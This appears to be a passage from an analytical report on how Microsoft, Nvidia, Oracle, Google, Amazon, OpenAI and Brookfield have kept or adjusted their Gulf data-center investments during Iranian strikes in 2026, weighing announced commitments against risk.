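Microsoft made the largest new announcement by an American cloud company. In September it said it would invest more than $10 billion in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait by 2030, according to Geo News' *Microsoft plans over $10bn Gulf investment with focus on resilience* (2026). If Microsoft spent all of that on AI clusters at Stargate UAE's price per gigawatt, it would get about a third of a gigawatt of capacity.

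Much of that money may not be new. Before the war, Trends MENA reported that Microsoft had invested $7.3 billion in the UAE since 2023 and would spend another $7.9 billion there by the end of 2029. A senior executive told reporters in September that Microsoft was "sustaining all the investments we planned", which suggests that the $10 billion includes what remains of the earlier promise. If so, only a few billion dollars would be new, spread over four countries. Still, keeping a $7.9 billion promise through a war costs Microsoft more than signing a memorandum.

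Microsoft also changed how it described its spending. *Microsoft doubles down on investment in the Gulf* (Warner, 2026) says the money is meant to strengthen the region's digital resilience. Microsoft presented the plan during the UN General Assembly as part of a framework with the four governments. Its president, Brad Smith, said there that the Middle East had an "opportunity to lead" (Combs, 2026, *Microsoft announces technology framework with UAE, Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia*). The emphasis on resilience implies that customers were worried about more attacks. It also suits Microsoft commercially, because customers that want to keep operating after losing a data center have to pay for a second copy of their systems.

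### Nvidia, Oracle and Google

Nvidia has shown its position mainly by continuing to sell. Its October plan with Humain covers up to 84 megawatts of chips. The full 84 megawatts would require about $1.8 billion of computing equipment if the project cost as much per gigawatt as Stargate UAE and 70 percent of that went to computing equipment. Nvidia would not receive all of that money.

Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that Stargate UAE will be able to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced AI models. His statement describes the demand he hopes for and does not address the risk of attack. Oracle has more reason for concern than Microsoft because it borrows heavily to build data centers and would still owe the money if a drone destroyed the servers.

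Google has said the least of the large cloud companies. *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) reports that in June Soliman included Google among the companies that "aren't going to walk away". But Soliman does not speak for Google, so his forecast does not commit the company.

### Brookfield's decision and reports of paused projects

In his CSIS article, Joseph Farsakh asks how a company's board could justify a ten-year investment in a region under drone and missile attack. Brookfield Asset Management, a Canadian investment firm, confirmed it would go ahead with a $20 billion data center partnership with the Qatar Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund. At Stargate UAE's cost per megawatt, $20 billion would pay for about 670 megawatts.

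Farsakh takes this as a sign that long-term, state-backed money is staying in the Gulf. He is probably right about Qatar's money, since the fund has strong reasons to invest at home. Brookfield's decision is weaker evidence about private investors, some of whom had paused lending in the region, because most of them lack a wealthy state to share their losses. Confirming a partnership also costs much less than building. Investors usually release money for such projects in stages, so Brookfield could honor the agreement and still wait for a ceasefire before starting a particular site.

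Inside Telecom's *IRGC’s AWS, Oracle Strikes Accelerated GCC’s AI Data Centers’ Militarization* refers to projects that companies paused or delayed, but does not name any. The article is a weak source, and its claim that Iran hit Oracle's facilities on March 1 conflicts with better-documented accounts of that day. It quotes Mark Richards, a lawyer at the firm BCLP, who says investment decisions now take longer because investors are pricing in the danger.

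Richards's account is believable because a company can postpone a decision from 2026 to 2027 without telling anyone, whereas cancelling a project would anger a Gulf government that might also be a customer and an investor. The lack of announced cancellations therefore doesn't mean the war has had little effect.

### What each company has at stake

| Company | Main interest in the Gulf | What it could lose in an attack | Commitment since the first strikes |
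|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Selling chips | Future orders | Up to 84 megawatts of chips for Humain |
| Amazon | Renting out cloud capacity | Buildings, servers and revenue | Saudi region kept on schedule, up to 50 megawatts with Humain |
| Microsoft | Renting out cloud capacity | Buildings, servers and revenue | More than $10 billion in four countries by 2030 |
| OpenAI | Computing, customers and possibly capital | Computing capacity and service to local customers | Four agreements in Abu Dhabi |
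| Brookfield | Returns on long-term investment | Its share of the buildings | $20 billion partnership in Qatar confirmed |

Amazon and Nvidia have both kept expanding in Saudi Arabia, so fear of losing property does not appear to have decided their positions. If it had, Amazon would be much more cautious than Nvidia, because Amazon has to repair its own buildings. Nvidia is paid when it sells its chips, so a drone that destroyed them would hurt the buyer first and might lead to a replacement order.

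The companies' interests show in the kind of commitment each has made. Nvidia is selling chips for delivery within months. Amazon is finishing a cloud region it had already announced and adding AI capacity slowly. OpenAI, which needs both computing and customers, has signed contracts to supply software while G42 builds the data center. Each company is staying in a way that limits its own losses, which is better explained by business interests than by a shared belief that the Gulf is safe.

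The companies may have judged the danger accurately and stayed in the Gulf because they expected to earn more than they would lose. None of them has published its assessment of the risk. Amazon's accounts show how reasonable staying can be for a very profitable company with data centers around the world.

A company's decision to stay is weak evidence against the critics, because they were mostly worried about the national interest and a company counts mainly its own losses. Amazon has to pay for a ruined building and may refund its customers, but it doesn't bear all the harm to people in Dubai who can't use their bank. Nor would OpenAI bear all the harm to the United States from losing scarce computing during a war.

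### Spreading data without leaving the Gulf

Investors and analysts told Semafor in March that businesses would store their data in more places, which would help Europe, while the UAE would remain active in AI. On this view, the strikes could even benefit cloud companies, because customers would pay for more storage. Amazon's share price had risen since the attacks, but this is weak evidence because many other things affect it, including demand for AI.

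The research firm DC Byte was also calm. It counted 233 data centers in the Gulf and found that the conflict had affected only a handful, and that operators had moved the major workloads elsewhere. But a count of buildings gives a small server room the same weight as a major cloud site, and damage to just two Amazon data centers disrupted services across the UAE. DC Byte also made its assessment before Amazon lost its whole Bahrain region in April and gave up on recovering some data in September.

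For ordinary cloud services, what Semafor's sources predicted has largely happened. Amazon's customers have mostly moved their work out of the damaged regions. Amazon is repairing its Emirati sites and preparing to open in Saudi Arabia, though it has no reopening date for Bahrain.

Microsoft's plan to build in four Gulf countries would protect customers from an attack on one of them, but Iranian weapons can reach all four. G42's overseas sites are weak evidence of a response to the strikes, because the company had long wanted to expand abroad and had built most of its American capacity for other reasons. OpenAI's local service, by contrast, brings more of the Emirati government's work onto chips inside the UAE.

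The prediction is least certain for frontier compute. Copying a bank's records to Frankfurt is cheap, but keeping enough spare chips there to replace a gigawatt cluster could cost billions of dollars. No company has announced that it is reserving advanced chips outside the Gulf in case Iran hits Stargate UAE. Winston Ma, a professor at New York University and an AI investor, told Fattah and colleagues that the large cloud companies would probably hedge by spreading their data centers around the world. He warned that without long-term commitments from these companies, Gulf funds could end up owning "high-tech real estate with empty servers".

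Early in the war, analysts quoted by KRDO warned that a long conflict could change American companies' plans for the Gulf. By early December the war had slowed some of those plans but not driven the companies out. A harder test will come when Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts are running and OpenAI and its partners have to decide whether to pay for the next 800. They will know much more than they did in 2025 about what Iran can hit.
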